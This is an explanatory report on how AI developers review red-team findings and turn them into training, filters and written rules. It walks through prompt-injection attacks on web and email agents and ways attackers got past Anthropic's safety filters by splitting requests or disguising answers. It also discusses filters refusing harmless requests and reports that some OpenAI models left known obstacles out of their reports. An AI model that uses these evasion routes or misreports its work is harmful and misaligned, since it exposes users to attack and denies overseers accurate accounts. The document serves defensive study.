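Tannenbaum and Cerasoli provide better evidence of cause and effect. They searched 1,561 references for studies that measured performance before and after a debrief, and found 31, with 46 samples. The debriefs lasted about 18 minutes on average. Their meta-analysis of these studies found an effect size of 0.67.

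An effect size of this kind is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. If people who hold no review average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect size of 0.67 means that people who hold one would average 66.7.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25 percent improvement, but scores in the example rise by only about 11 percent. The 25 fits a change in rank. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a review does better than about 75 percent of the people without one, compared with 50 percent if reviews had no effect.

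The true benefit may be somewhat smaller. Three studies had very large effects, from 2.83 to 4.71, which Tannenbaum and Cerasoli could not explain, and without them the average falls to 0.54. Studies that used objective measures averaged 0.58, while those that relied on subjective judgment averaged 1.07. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers only compared people with their own earlier performance, so practice alone could account for some of the gain. Practice probably doesn't account for most of the gain, since the 17 samples with a separate control group averaged 0.72, or 0.52 without the extreme results. But many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random.

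Keiser and Arthur published another meta-analysis in 2021. Its pooled effect was 0.79, according to Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022), in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, a group that included Arthur. Keiser and Arthur examined attitudes and knowledge as well as performance, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, lists the features that they found to matter. Some differ from the earlier results:

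| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | 0.75 with one and 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Teams did better when they led their own reviews; individuals did better with an expert |
| Structure | 0.69 if high, 0.54 if moderate and 0.32 if absent, but only one study had none | Made no important difference |
| Recordings and records | 0.66 with video or similar aids, 0.62 without | Objective records made reviews more effective overall |
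| Length | No clear relationship | Reviews over 20 minutes worked better for individuals than for teams |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found that team debriefs had an effect size of 1.20 on measures of team performance and 0.41 on measures of individual performance. Removing the extreme results lowers the first figure to 0.55, which weakens the case for reviewing and measuring at the same level.

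This evidence does not settle whether an AI team needs an outside facilitator. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomized trial, found that both groups improved their teamwork by similar amounts, although the guided group rated its debriefing as more effective. Developers can more easily act on the evidence for objective records, because they can log everything an agent reads and does.

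### Reviewing successes as well as failures

People naturally ask why they failed but seldom ask why they succeeded. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) tested whether people should review their successes too. They studied 98 soldiers from two companies of an elite Israeli unit taking a navigation course. In each exercise, a soldier memorized a route and walked it alone, finding about five points along the way. A commander then spent about 15 minutes reviewing the exercise with the soldier. In the second week, one company reviewed only failures, as the unit usually did, and the other reviewed both failures and successes.

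Over three exercises that week, the average score rose from 46 to 76 in the company that reviewed both successes and failures, and from 54 to 71 in the other company. Ellis and Davidi also interviewed ten soldiers from each company about the causes of one success and one failure. Before the change, both groups named about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. A week later, the soldiers who had reviewed their successes named about seven causes for a success, while the others still named four.

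The result on performance is fragile. It only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the company that improved more had started lower, so it had more room to improve. Each condition had only one company, so any other difference between the two companies could have affected the scores. The army would not allow a group without reviews, so the experiment cannot show how much reviews help in general.

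Still, a red team can adopt the idea with almost no extra work, because testers already have records of the attacks that failed. Comparing these with the attacks that worked can narrow down the cause.

### Whether the benefit lasts, and whether it spreads

Most of these studies measured the same people repeating a similar task soon afterwards. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis, 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations. The other six came from real settings and had an average effect size of 0.56, but this does not show whether a large organization changes months later.

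Muñoz and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasts by having Chilean students practice escaping from a burning building in a video game. After each session, half the students held a ten-minute review and the other half read unrelated passages. When 84 of them returned about 12 weeks later, the two groups had retained their skills about equally well. However, the reviews had not produced a clear advantage during the original training either, so there was little benefit to lose. They also describe an earlier randomized trial that found an improvement among anesthetists after six to nine months, but of only 3.5 percent.

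In the fire experiment, the students who held reviews rated their own understanding higher but didn't clearly perform better. Together with the pediatric trial, this is a good reason not to judge reviews by asking participants whether they found them useful.

Evidence about whole organizations is mostly descriptive. *How organizations learn*, a study of an Israeli F-16 squadron, found that pilots' reviews after each flight produced lessons for individuals, the squadron and the entire air force. *"A debriefer must be neutral" and other debriefing myths* reports that debriefing in hospitals is associated with shorter operations and fewer adverse events, but this may be because well-run hospitals are more likely to make time for debriefing.

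Another problem for AI developers is that the staff attend the review, but the model has to improve. A soldier who works out why a route went wrong can walk the next one differently, but an engineer who works out why a model leaked a password still has to change the training data, the tests or the product. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect red teamers to get better at attacking and engineers at diagnosis, but no direct evidence that the next model will be safer.

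### A review of one AI finding

The previous section described an invented finding in which an agent obeyed a hidden instruction on a web page in 8 of the red team's 20 attempts and sent a user's passwords to a stranger. An engineer could treat this as a bug and add a filter that stops saved passwords from going to any website except the one they belong to. The red team would repeat the 20 attempts, no passwords would leak, and the engineer would ask to close the finding.

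The company should add that filter immediately and also hold a review. The red teamer attends, along with the people who trained the agent, wrote its safety tests and built the filter, and the product manager who approved the agent's access to saved passwords. An engineer from another product leads the discussion, and everyone has the full logs.

The review begins with what was supposed to happen. Under the company's rules, the agent should treat text on a web page as information and follow instructions only from the user. Before launch, it resisted hidden instructions in 495 of 500 tests, so the company expected a failure rate of about 1 percent, but the red team found a rate of 40 percent.

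The red teamer then explains the attack, as the enemy commander does in an Army review. In ten attempts, the user asked the agent to register on a website, and the agent obeyed the hidden instruction eight times. In the other ten, the user asked for a summary of the same page, and the agent never obeyed the instruction. Reviewing only the eight failures would not have revealed this difference.

**Why did training produce the behavior?** The training staff find that they rewarded the agent for completing web forms, which often required following instructions on the page, such as entering a confirmation code. The only training examples with hostile pages were summarizing tasks. The agent may therefore have learned to resist a page's instructions when summarizing it but follow them when filling in a form.

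The team can test this explanation before paying for more training. If it is right, a hidden instruction to change the delivery address on an order form should also work, but a hidden instruction on a page the agent is reading only to compare prices should usually fail. The red team can try each one 20 times the same day. If the results don't fit, the team needs another explanation.

**Why did earlier tests miss it?** The 500 tests were written when the agent could only read pages. The company later let it fill in forms and use saved passwords, but nobody was responsible for updating the tests. The 99 percent score was accurate for summaries but didn't measure how the agent handled forms.

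**Which decision would have caught the failure?** The product manager approved access to passwords after seeing the 99 percent score. Ellis and Davidi warn that knowing how something turned out distorts people's view of earlier decisions, so the facilitator asks what the manager could see at the time. The approval form showed one overall score and did not list the tasks behind it, so anyone in that job might have made the same choice. A question on the form about whether password access had been tested would probably have exposed the gap in testing. OpenAI faced a similar question about its release checks after an update made its model flatter users.

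The group agrees on three changes and names an owner for each:

| Cause | Change | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages appeared only in summarizing examples | Add them to form-filling examples | Head of agent training |
| Tests did not keep up with the agent's abilities | Write new tests before adding an ability | Head of testing |
| The approval form hid what the score covered | List every ability that nobody has tested | Product director |

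The filter alone would have protected passwords, but an attacker could still have used a form to redirect a parcel. The filter would also have left the approval process unchanged, so the company could have relied on the same 500 tests to give the agent access to bank accounts.

The review should end with a date for the next attempt. Darling and colleagues recommend a short before-action review, in which a team writes down the result it intends, the challenges it expects, what it has learned from similar situations and what will make it succeed this time. Here, the team might predict that the retrained agent will obey hidden instructions in fewer than 2 percent of form-filling tasks, including instructions unrelated to passwords. If the red team still succeeds 10 percent of the time, the group meets again and starts with the part of its explanation that failed.

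No developer can hold a full review for every successful prompt, and the telecom company's experience is a warning against adding a new check after each one. Full reviews make sense for severe findings and for those that contradict an earlier test. A failure rate of 40 percent where the company expected 1 percent means something was wrong with the tests as well as the agent.

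## Turning findings into training and safeguards

In the invented case of the agent that sent passwords to a stranger, the head of agent training agreed to add hostile web pages to the form-filling examples. The red team had eight successful attacks to share, but an agent trained only on those might learn little more than to avoid eight particular pages. Developers therefore usually turn a few findings into thousands of training examples. They can also leave the model unchanged and change something around it, such as a filter or the list of things an agent may open.

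### The repair loop

To repair a fault, the staff who run post-training start with the red team's confirmed examples and generate similar cases, varying everything except the fault. For the password agent, they would vary the website, the form, the wording of the hidden instruction and what it asks for. They would also include ordinary pages whose instructions the agent should follow, such as "enter the code we sent you", or the agent could learn to ignore web pages altogether.

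The developer then needs a grader, a person or program that scores what the model does. The policy team supplies the rule, and the post-training staff turn it into a scoring guide for people or another model. It is easy to write a bad guide. If the grader for the password agent checked only whether a password had leaked, an agent that refused to fill in any form would get full marks, so the grader also has to check that the agent finished the user's task.

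In post-training, developers can use red-team findings to teach the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or to learn which of two answers is better. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The red team then attacks the new version while other testers check that it has not become worse at ordinary work. Someone with authority over releases decides whether customers get it. The next round of training uses any attacks that still work.

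Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) is an early account of such a loop, which it calls a "break-fix" cycle. Phi-3 was a family of small language models. The post-training team took public safety datasets, had GPT-4 rewrite some of the answers, and added new examples for risks that Microsoft's AI Red Team had reported. It mixed these with ordinary training examples, compared several candidate versions of the model, and sent the most promising to the red team.

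The red team worked independently and took its categories of harm from a company-wide standard, so it was not limited to what the training data covered. Its testers played two kinds of user, one who asks directly for harmful content and one who tries to get it with publicly known tricks. Software ran and scored many of the conversations, and the testers corrected its mistakes. Their findings then shaped the next round of training data.

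After several rounds, harmful answers to the red team's prompts had fallen by 75 percent on average. The same team's findings had guided the training, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle attacks the team had not thought of. Microsoft later tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in English, Chinese, Dutch and Spanish. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but testers who drew it into role-playing over several messages got harmful content in all four languages.

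### Generating thousands of attacks

Google DeepMind has automated more of the process of turning red-team findings into training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore hidden instructions, such as an order in an email to send the user's passport number to a stranger.

The team first built a large set of realistic conversations with different tools and histories, and with invented private information. Automated attackers then searched for hidden instructions that made the model reveal the information. The team used the successful instructions as seeds to generate many thousands more.

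Each attack also needed an example of the right response. To produce these, the team added a warning to the prompt, telling the model not to reveal private information, and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A second model, which could not see the hostile text, compared each response with the user's request and rejected any that did something the user had not asked for. The team then trained Gemini on the remaining responses, with the warning removed from the prompts, so that it would behave as if the warning were still there. A Gemini model had written the responses, so they were close to Gemini's normal style and training on them was less likely to damage its other abilities. The team also used reinforcement learning, which did not need example responses.

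Earlier research found that training on attacks can make a model less useful, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots' answers. This is a coarse check because the leaderboard would not show whether the model, when used as an agent, had started to ignore legitimate instructions in its user's email.

### Fixing the examples but not the fault

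Google DeepMind first tested the repair with 1,799 prompts containing attacks built for the older Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92 percent on that model to 18 percent on Gemini 2.5. The team then used its automated attack systems to refine attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
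| TAP (ordinary sentences) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary sentences) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate across the six comparisons fell from 89 to 42 percent. The training stopped almost all attacks made of random-looking text, even in the calendar task, whose tool the team had deliberately left out of the training data. But TAP, which uses persuasive sentences, still succeeded almost every time in that task, so the model's resistance to persuasion generalized much less than its resistance to random-looking text.

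These tests covered the model alone, and the public versions of Gemini have further protections. When the team put the warning back into the prompt, TAP's success rate in the calendar task dropped from 94.6 to 6.2 percent. The warning had already held the rate to 10.8 percent on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this task came from a few sentences of instruction. The warning has drawbacks in a real product, because people sometimes want an assistant to send their passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it works well in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one wrong action, but may do worse against a longer attack.

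A developer can guard against a narrow fix by leaving whole categories of cases out of the training data, as Google DeepMind did with the calendar tool, and by testing the new version with new attacks. The old attacks are worth keeping as regression tests, but a model can pass all of them and still have the fault. Even the new attacks were an incomplete test in Google DeepMind's case, because it used the same three methods to help produce the training data and to test the result.

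### Repairing a product that people already use

Atlas is an OpenAI web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a fix that began with automated red teaming and reached every user in an update.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would react, including its private reasoning. The attacker then revises the instruction and tries again, sometimes several times. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that were not in its human red team's findings or in outside reports.

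OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, concentrating on attacks that the current one failed to resist. It also gave records of successful attacks to staff who work on monitoring, the agent's standing instructions and safeguards elsewhere in the system. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can have the automated attacker imitate that technique and repeat the process.

The account shows that a finding led to a product update, but OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after the update. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the new agent withstood an attacker that had practiced against it, which was the test that changed the assessment of Gemini.

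### Filtering the conversation

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These filters are separate models that monitor a conversation as it happens and cut it off if it looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one filter checked the user's messages and another checked the model's answers. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules.

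*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further red teaming exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces that the input filter did not connect. They could also get the model to answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the question, which the output filter did not see.

Anthropic replaced the filters with a single one that reads the answer together with the question, rather than training them on each new disguise. This dealt with the cause, but it increased the compute used for filtering by half. In the next version, a filter that needed little compute read everything and passed only suspicious conversations to a stronger one. The latest version replaces that first filter with a probe, a very small calculation on the main model's internal activity.

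Red teamers attacked all four designs, trying to get detailed answers to eight test questions. Anthropic counted a weakness as serious if one method produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
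| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in protection is less certain. If red teamers had found weaknesses at the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would still have turned up no more than one about 12 percent of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards for red teamers partway through.

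No one in the reward program found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the third design. Experts outside the program did, with automated tools and a lot of effort, so a low rate of discovery partly reflects who was looking.

### Choosing where to put the fix

The same finding can lead to changes in several places, and a developer often needs a quick fix until a better one is ready. The speeds in this table are rough, since they depend on the company and the fault.

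| Where the fix sits | Speed | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Slow, because it needs a new training run | Every copy of the model, including downloaded ones | Lasts until someone trains the missing material back in |
| Post-training | Slow to moderate | Every product that uses the new version | The next model may need the same training again |
| Filter | Moderate, with no change to the main model | Only conversations that pass through it | Can protect later models, though attackers adapt |
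| Product instructions | Fast, because someone only edits text | One product | Works only while the model obeys and the text stays in place |
| Access limits | Fast | The users, accounts or tools they cover | Hold whatever the model does, until someone lifts them |

On the same day, the company could block the password agent from releasing passwords to unfamiliar sites. It could add an instruction about forms that week and put the new examples into the next round of post-training. The block and the instruction should stay in place until the red team has attacked the retrained agent, and perhaps longer.

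Some faults are much better addressed by training the model than by filtering what users write. If a user tells a coding agent to "clean the folder", the agent may delete files the user needed, but a filter would find little to catch in the request. OpenAI addressed this risk in GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, through safety training specific to that model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment of the model its "primary lever" against misbehavior and treats monitoring as an additional layer. It runs this monitoring whenever the released model uses tools, which takes significant computing power.

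Access limits can protect users even when the model does not recognize an attack. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas launched with a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without the user's accounts, and another mode that kept users watching while the agent acted on sensitive sites. OpenAI still recommends the logged-out mode whenever a task does not need an account. An agent without access to an inbox cannot forward its contents, however persuasive the hidden instruction is. It also cannot answer the user's email, so people who want it to do that will turn the protection off.

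**Removing material from training.** The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced a harder choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 because it was about to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and people who run a model on their own computers can leave out the developer's filters and instructions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data.

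On Moonshot AI's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cut solved 90.5 percent of the tasks. The released model solved 81 percent, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement, since finding flaws in software requires many of the same abilities as writing software. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the cut probably applied to the later training and left in place the abilities K3 already had.

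Government testers in Britain and the United States had examined K3 that summer, and The Decoder reported that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Moonshot gave a more general reason for the cut, saying it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do.

**Adding instructions to a product.** OpenAI made a much smaller fix in November 2026 by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's tests had shown that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles, such as a missing file they needed, out of their reports. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the extra instructions substantially reduce these omissions.

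Codex users benefited without waiting for another model. But the tendency is still in the model, and a company that builds its own product on GPT-6.2 does not automatically receive the Codex instructions. OpenAI would need to change the training to extend the benefit to those customers. Until it does, someone has to remember why the instructions are there.

### When a fix blocks harmless requests

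A model can score better on safety tests by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Microsoft checked for this with XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Many of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
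| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

In general, the models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, but the tradeoff varied a great deal. Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but only a fifth as many harmless ones, so not all refusals of harmless prompts were necessary for safety.

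Ordinary users rarely write prompts as awkward as these, so a filter in a real product makes mistakes far less often, but even a low rate can affect many people. Suppose a service handles 10 million queries a day, and 100 of them, or one in 100,000, are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter that refuses 0.05 percent of all queries, as Anthropic's latest one did in a month of testing on real traffic, would refuse 5,000 a day. If it caught 95 of the 100 dangerous queries, the other 4,905 refusals would be mistakes, and only about one refusal in 53 would be justified.

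That many refusals may be acceptable for a filter that prevents help with a weapon, but would be too many for a filter against mild rudeness. At the 0.38 percent that Anthropic reported for its first filters in 2025, a service handling 10 million queries a day would refuse 38,000 of them. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with that figure, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 percent, so the new design explains little of the drop from 0.38 percent.

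A second filter helps a great deal. Anthropic's probe flagged about 5.5 percent of traffic, which would mean 550,000 queries a day in the example. If the probe refused them all, the service would be close to unusable for some people. Because it only passes them to the second filter for a closer check, it can be set to flag more queries than should be refused.

False alarms affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters did. The average false-alarm rate across all traffic could therefore be low even if chemistry teachers were refused every week. The developer should measure false alarms separately for groups whose work is close to the forbidden subject.

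The errors from small fixes also add up. If a company responds to 20 findings with 20 separate filters, and each wrongly blocks a different 0.05 percent of harmless queries, together they block about 1 percent. At 10 million harmless queries a day, that is about 100,000 wrongly blocked every day. Each filter's owner could truthfully report that it rarely makes a mistake, so someone needs to be responsible for the combined error rate.

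### When the next model lacks the fix

A more capable model is not always harder to fool, though developers often hope it will be. Google DeepMind had attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that the models' general abilities improved dramatically, but their resistance to hidden instructions did not improve as much. Some models that were better at following instructions were easier to attack, presumably because they followed the attacker's instructions better too.

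Safeguards can also weaken from one release to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for the two models, quotes the company as saying that it found "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. OpenAI caught the problem because it tested jailbreak resistance again. Mowshowitz considers the fix only partial.

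A fix that has been moved into a filter may still have to be rebuilt for a new model. A separate filter that reads text can guard a new model with little change, but Anthropic's probe reads the internal activity of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the published tests. A model with different internals needs a new probe. The training examples and the grader are the parts most worth saving, as long as the next team knows they exist and what they were for.

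### Whether repeated patching makes a model robust

OpenAI is optimistic that fixes accumulate. Its automated attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, and has more computing power than most criminals could afford. If the attacker finds attacks first and OpenAI quickly trains the agent against them, each round should leave fewer attacks for others to find. The rate of serious weaknesses in Anthropic's filters has fallen, which fits this view, but the numbers are small.

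Shi and colleagues are more skeptical about training. They argue that nobody can list every possible attack, so training protects against the known ones and gives an unknown amount of protection against the rest. They cite a long line of research on image recognition and other systems, which has led most academics to conclude that training alone cannot fully solve the problem. Experts told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that the risks are "a feature not a bug". An agent is useful because it acts on what it reads, and current models do not reliably distinguish the user's instructions from other text that contains instructions.

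The two camps are closer than they sound. OpenAI also says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that its goal is to make attacks more difficult and costly. The camps still disagree about how much the cost rises and whether that is enough.

For an attacker who wants money, a simple condition helps. An attack is worth building if

*N* × *p* × *g* > *C*

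where *N* is the number of agents it reaches, *p* is its success rate, *g* is the gain from each success and *C* is the cost of building it. Against a Gemini 2.0 Flash model without defenses, Google DeepMind's automated methods produced highly successful attacks for less than $10. Suppose such an attack reaches 10,000 agents and earns $2 each time it works. At a success rate of 92 percent, the attacker takes in $18,400. If a patch cuts the rate to 18 percent, the attacker still takes in $3,600 for an outlay of $10.

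To make that attack unprofitable, the developer would have to raise its cost several hundredfold or block it before it reached 28 agents. This is a good argument for OpenAI's emphasis on speed, because a fast repair reduces *N* even if the next attack is just as cheap to build.

Google DeepMind's results give only mixed evidence that patching raises *C*. On the email task, the best TAP attack took 2,700 queries to build against Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 against the retrained Gemini 2.5, though it was less successful against 2.5. The best Actor Critic attack went from 540 queries to 1,560. These counts depend on when each search happened to find its best result, but they do not show the steep rise that a defender would want.

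Someone who wants to build a weapon may need only one success, so profit is the wrong measure for them. Anthropic's filters do seem to make the work harder for such a person. A red teamer took 30 hours to find the one serious weakness in the latest design. Disguising a conversation can also make the model's answers worse. In Anthropic's tests of two disguises, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. These obstacles could defeat an amateur, but 30 hours is not much to a determined group, and the gap between the two disguises suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

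On this evidence, patching has made known attacks less successful and some new ones harder to find, but it has not made any model robust against an attacker who adapts. Patching works best when the forbidden subject is narrow, as with weapons, and worst when an agent has to read whatever content it encounters and act on some of it.

Some researchers would rather not depend on the model's judgment. Shi and colleagues point to CaMeL, a design that treats the model as an untrusted part of a larger system. The password filter in the invented case follows the same principle, because it works however the attacker words the hidden instruction. Such a rule is harder to write for a delivery address, because the agent must be able to give it to any shop the user chooses.

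## Turning findings into written rules

Staff can train a model to give the right answer only if somebody has decided what the right answer is. Some red-team findings show that nobody has, and others show that the company has a rule but its staff interpret it differently.

### Deciding whether a finding breaks a rule

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI sorts the examples from a red-team campaign. The procedure comes down to three questions:

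1. Does an existing policy cover the example? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the example break that policy? If so, the model or a safeguard has failed, and somebody has to repair it. If not, the company permits the behavior.
3. Should the company write a new policy, or change how it wants the model to behave?

Two invented findings show the difference between the options in question 3. In one, a tester gets a chatbot to write 100 restaurant reviews by nonexistent customers, and the company has no policy on fake reviews. It probably needs one, because people will do this on purpose and staff need grounds for suspending their accounts. In the other, the chatbot replies in English to questions asked in Welsh. Here the company only needs to decide which language the model should use, since nobody is misusing anything and a prohibition would not help.

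A single exchange is not always enough to answer question 2. One invented review might be a writing exercise, but 100 from the same account are probably commercial. Ahmad and colleagues note that OpenAI enforces some policies by monitoring use and acting against accounts, so red-teamers cannot tell from the model's answers alone whether those policies work.

A finding is easiest to lose when the answer to question 2 is no. In the invented case of the translated scam email, the company's fraud rule mentioned only "creating" deceptive messages. A literal-minded reviewer could decide that the rule covers fraud but a translation does not break it, so nothing needs fixing. Another reviewer could decide that the rule does not cover translations at all and move on to question 3, where the company would notice the gap. To avoid losing such findings, a developer could send someone with the power to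 change the rules every finding that the tester rated as serious but the rules permit.

### Choosing a voice for GPT-4o

More than 100 outside red teamers tested successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, as OpenAI prepared the model to hold spoken conversations, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Together the testers spoke 45 languages. In rare cases during testing, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked.

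OpenAI allowed the model to use only a few preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. The narrowest rule, against imitating the user, would still have let the model sound like a politician or a stranger in a recording. Under the rule OpenAI chose, any other voice is an error, so engineers can tell whether an output is correct without working out whose voice it is. OpenAI may have settled on preset voices before anyone heard the model imitate a user, because it already knew about the risk of impersonation from Voice Engine, an earlier speech system.

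During post-training, the developers gave the model examples of ideal answers in the approved voices. They also built a classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and cuts the model off if the voice does not match. They tested the classifier on clips of the wrong preset voice, of the model copying a voice from the prompt, and of various human speakers.

The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests. Its alarms were correct 96 percent of the time in English and 95 percent in other languages. Wrong voices were probably more common in the tests than in ordinary conversations. If so, a larger share of alarms would be false in real use. OpenAI acknowledged that it was cutting off more non-English conversations than necessary. It also acknowledged that the model could still slip into another voice, so enforcing the rule depended on the classifier.

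Other rules for GPT-4o had to distinguish between similar requests. The model was not supposed to identify people by their voices, but it could name the source of a famous quotation. If a stranger recited "four score and seven years ago", it should attribute the words to Abraham Lincoln, but it should refuse to name a celebrity reading an ordinary sentence. Because the rule specified both what to refuse and what to answer, OpenAI could test both. Between an early version and the released one, correct refusals rose from 83 to 98 percent, and correct answers to permitted questions rose from 70 to 83 percent. Testing only refusals would have missed that the released model still got about one in six permitted questions wrong.

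Sometimes a crude rule is good enough for a while. OpenAI instructed the model not to sing at all during a limited early trial of its voice mode, to avoid reproducing copyrighted music.

### Which document to change

A finding can lead to changes in at least three documents, and each affects the model or its users by a different route.

| Document | What it governs | How a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
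| Usage policy | What people may do with the product | Staff and software monitor use, block answers, and warn or suspend users |
| Behavior specification | How the model should behave | Staff train the model toward it and test against it |
| Grading instructions | How a person or program scores an answer | The scores shape the next round of training |

A usage policy can take effect without new training. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who submits input to its products, including businesses that build on its model, Claude. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the user or slow, limit, or end their access.

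OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change, that people from many departments approve the final text, and that problems seen in development and testing regularly prompt updates. OpenAI usually aims to describe the behavior it expects from its models up to three months ahead.

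They also have to decide how much authority to give each rule. Users and developers cannot override the Spec's hard rules, but they can override its defaults, though sometimes only with an explicit instruction. For the scam translations, this choice matters as much as the wording, because if the new rule were a default, a criminal could switch it off by asking.

Of the three, grading instructions affect the model most directly. If a company changes its specification to prohibit translating scams but its graders still mark those translations as harmless, training will keep rewarding them. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when tests flag a problem, the company can update its reward models, which score answers during training, or adjust the standing instructions of a model already in use.

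When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the Spec. Sometimes the rule is wrong, but rewriting it is also the easiest way to make a finding disappear, because the model then complies without having changed. A developer that closes a finding this way should record it as an accepted risk, not as fixed.

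### When developers name the reason for a new rule

Companies often publish new rules without explaining in detail what prompted them. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), for example, attributes that year's revision to user feedback, product changes, new regulation and enforcement priorities.

Anthropic was more specific a year later. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic's policy already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The company merged them into one section on deceptive campaigns, which covers commercial as well as political deception and also prohibits building tools for such campaigns. These findings came from real misuse, not from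 a red team, but the update gives outsiders the information they need: what happened, what was wrong with the old text, and what replaced it.

Anthropic also tests its policies deliberately, in a process it calls policy vulnerability testing. Outside experts in subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health identify a concern, and testers then try difficult prompts to see whether the model's answers follow the policy. Anthropic reports that the results directly shape its policies, training and detection systems. In its published example, from before the 2024 US election, Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, looked for cases where Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic responded with a banner that sent people with questions about voting to an up-to-date source, rather than with a new rule. That was sensible, since a rule about honesty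 can't give a model facts from after its training.

Companies also loosen rules. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic's new policy dropped a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting by campaigns and took journalism off the list of high-risk uses. There may be good reasons for both changes. Before relaxing any rule, a developer should look up the findings that led to it and rerun the attacks they describe.

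### OpenAI's move toward values

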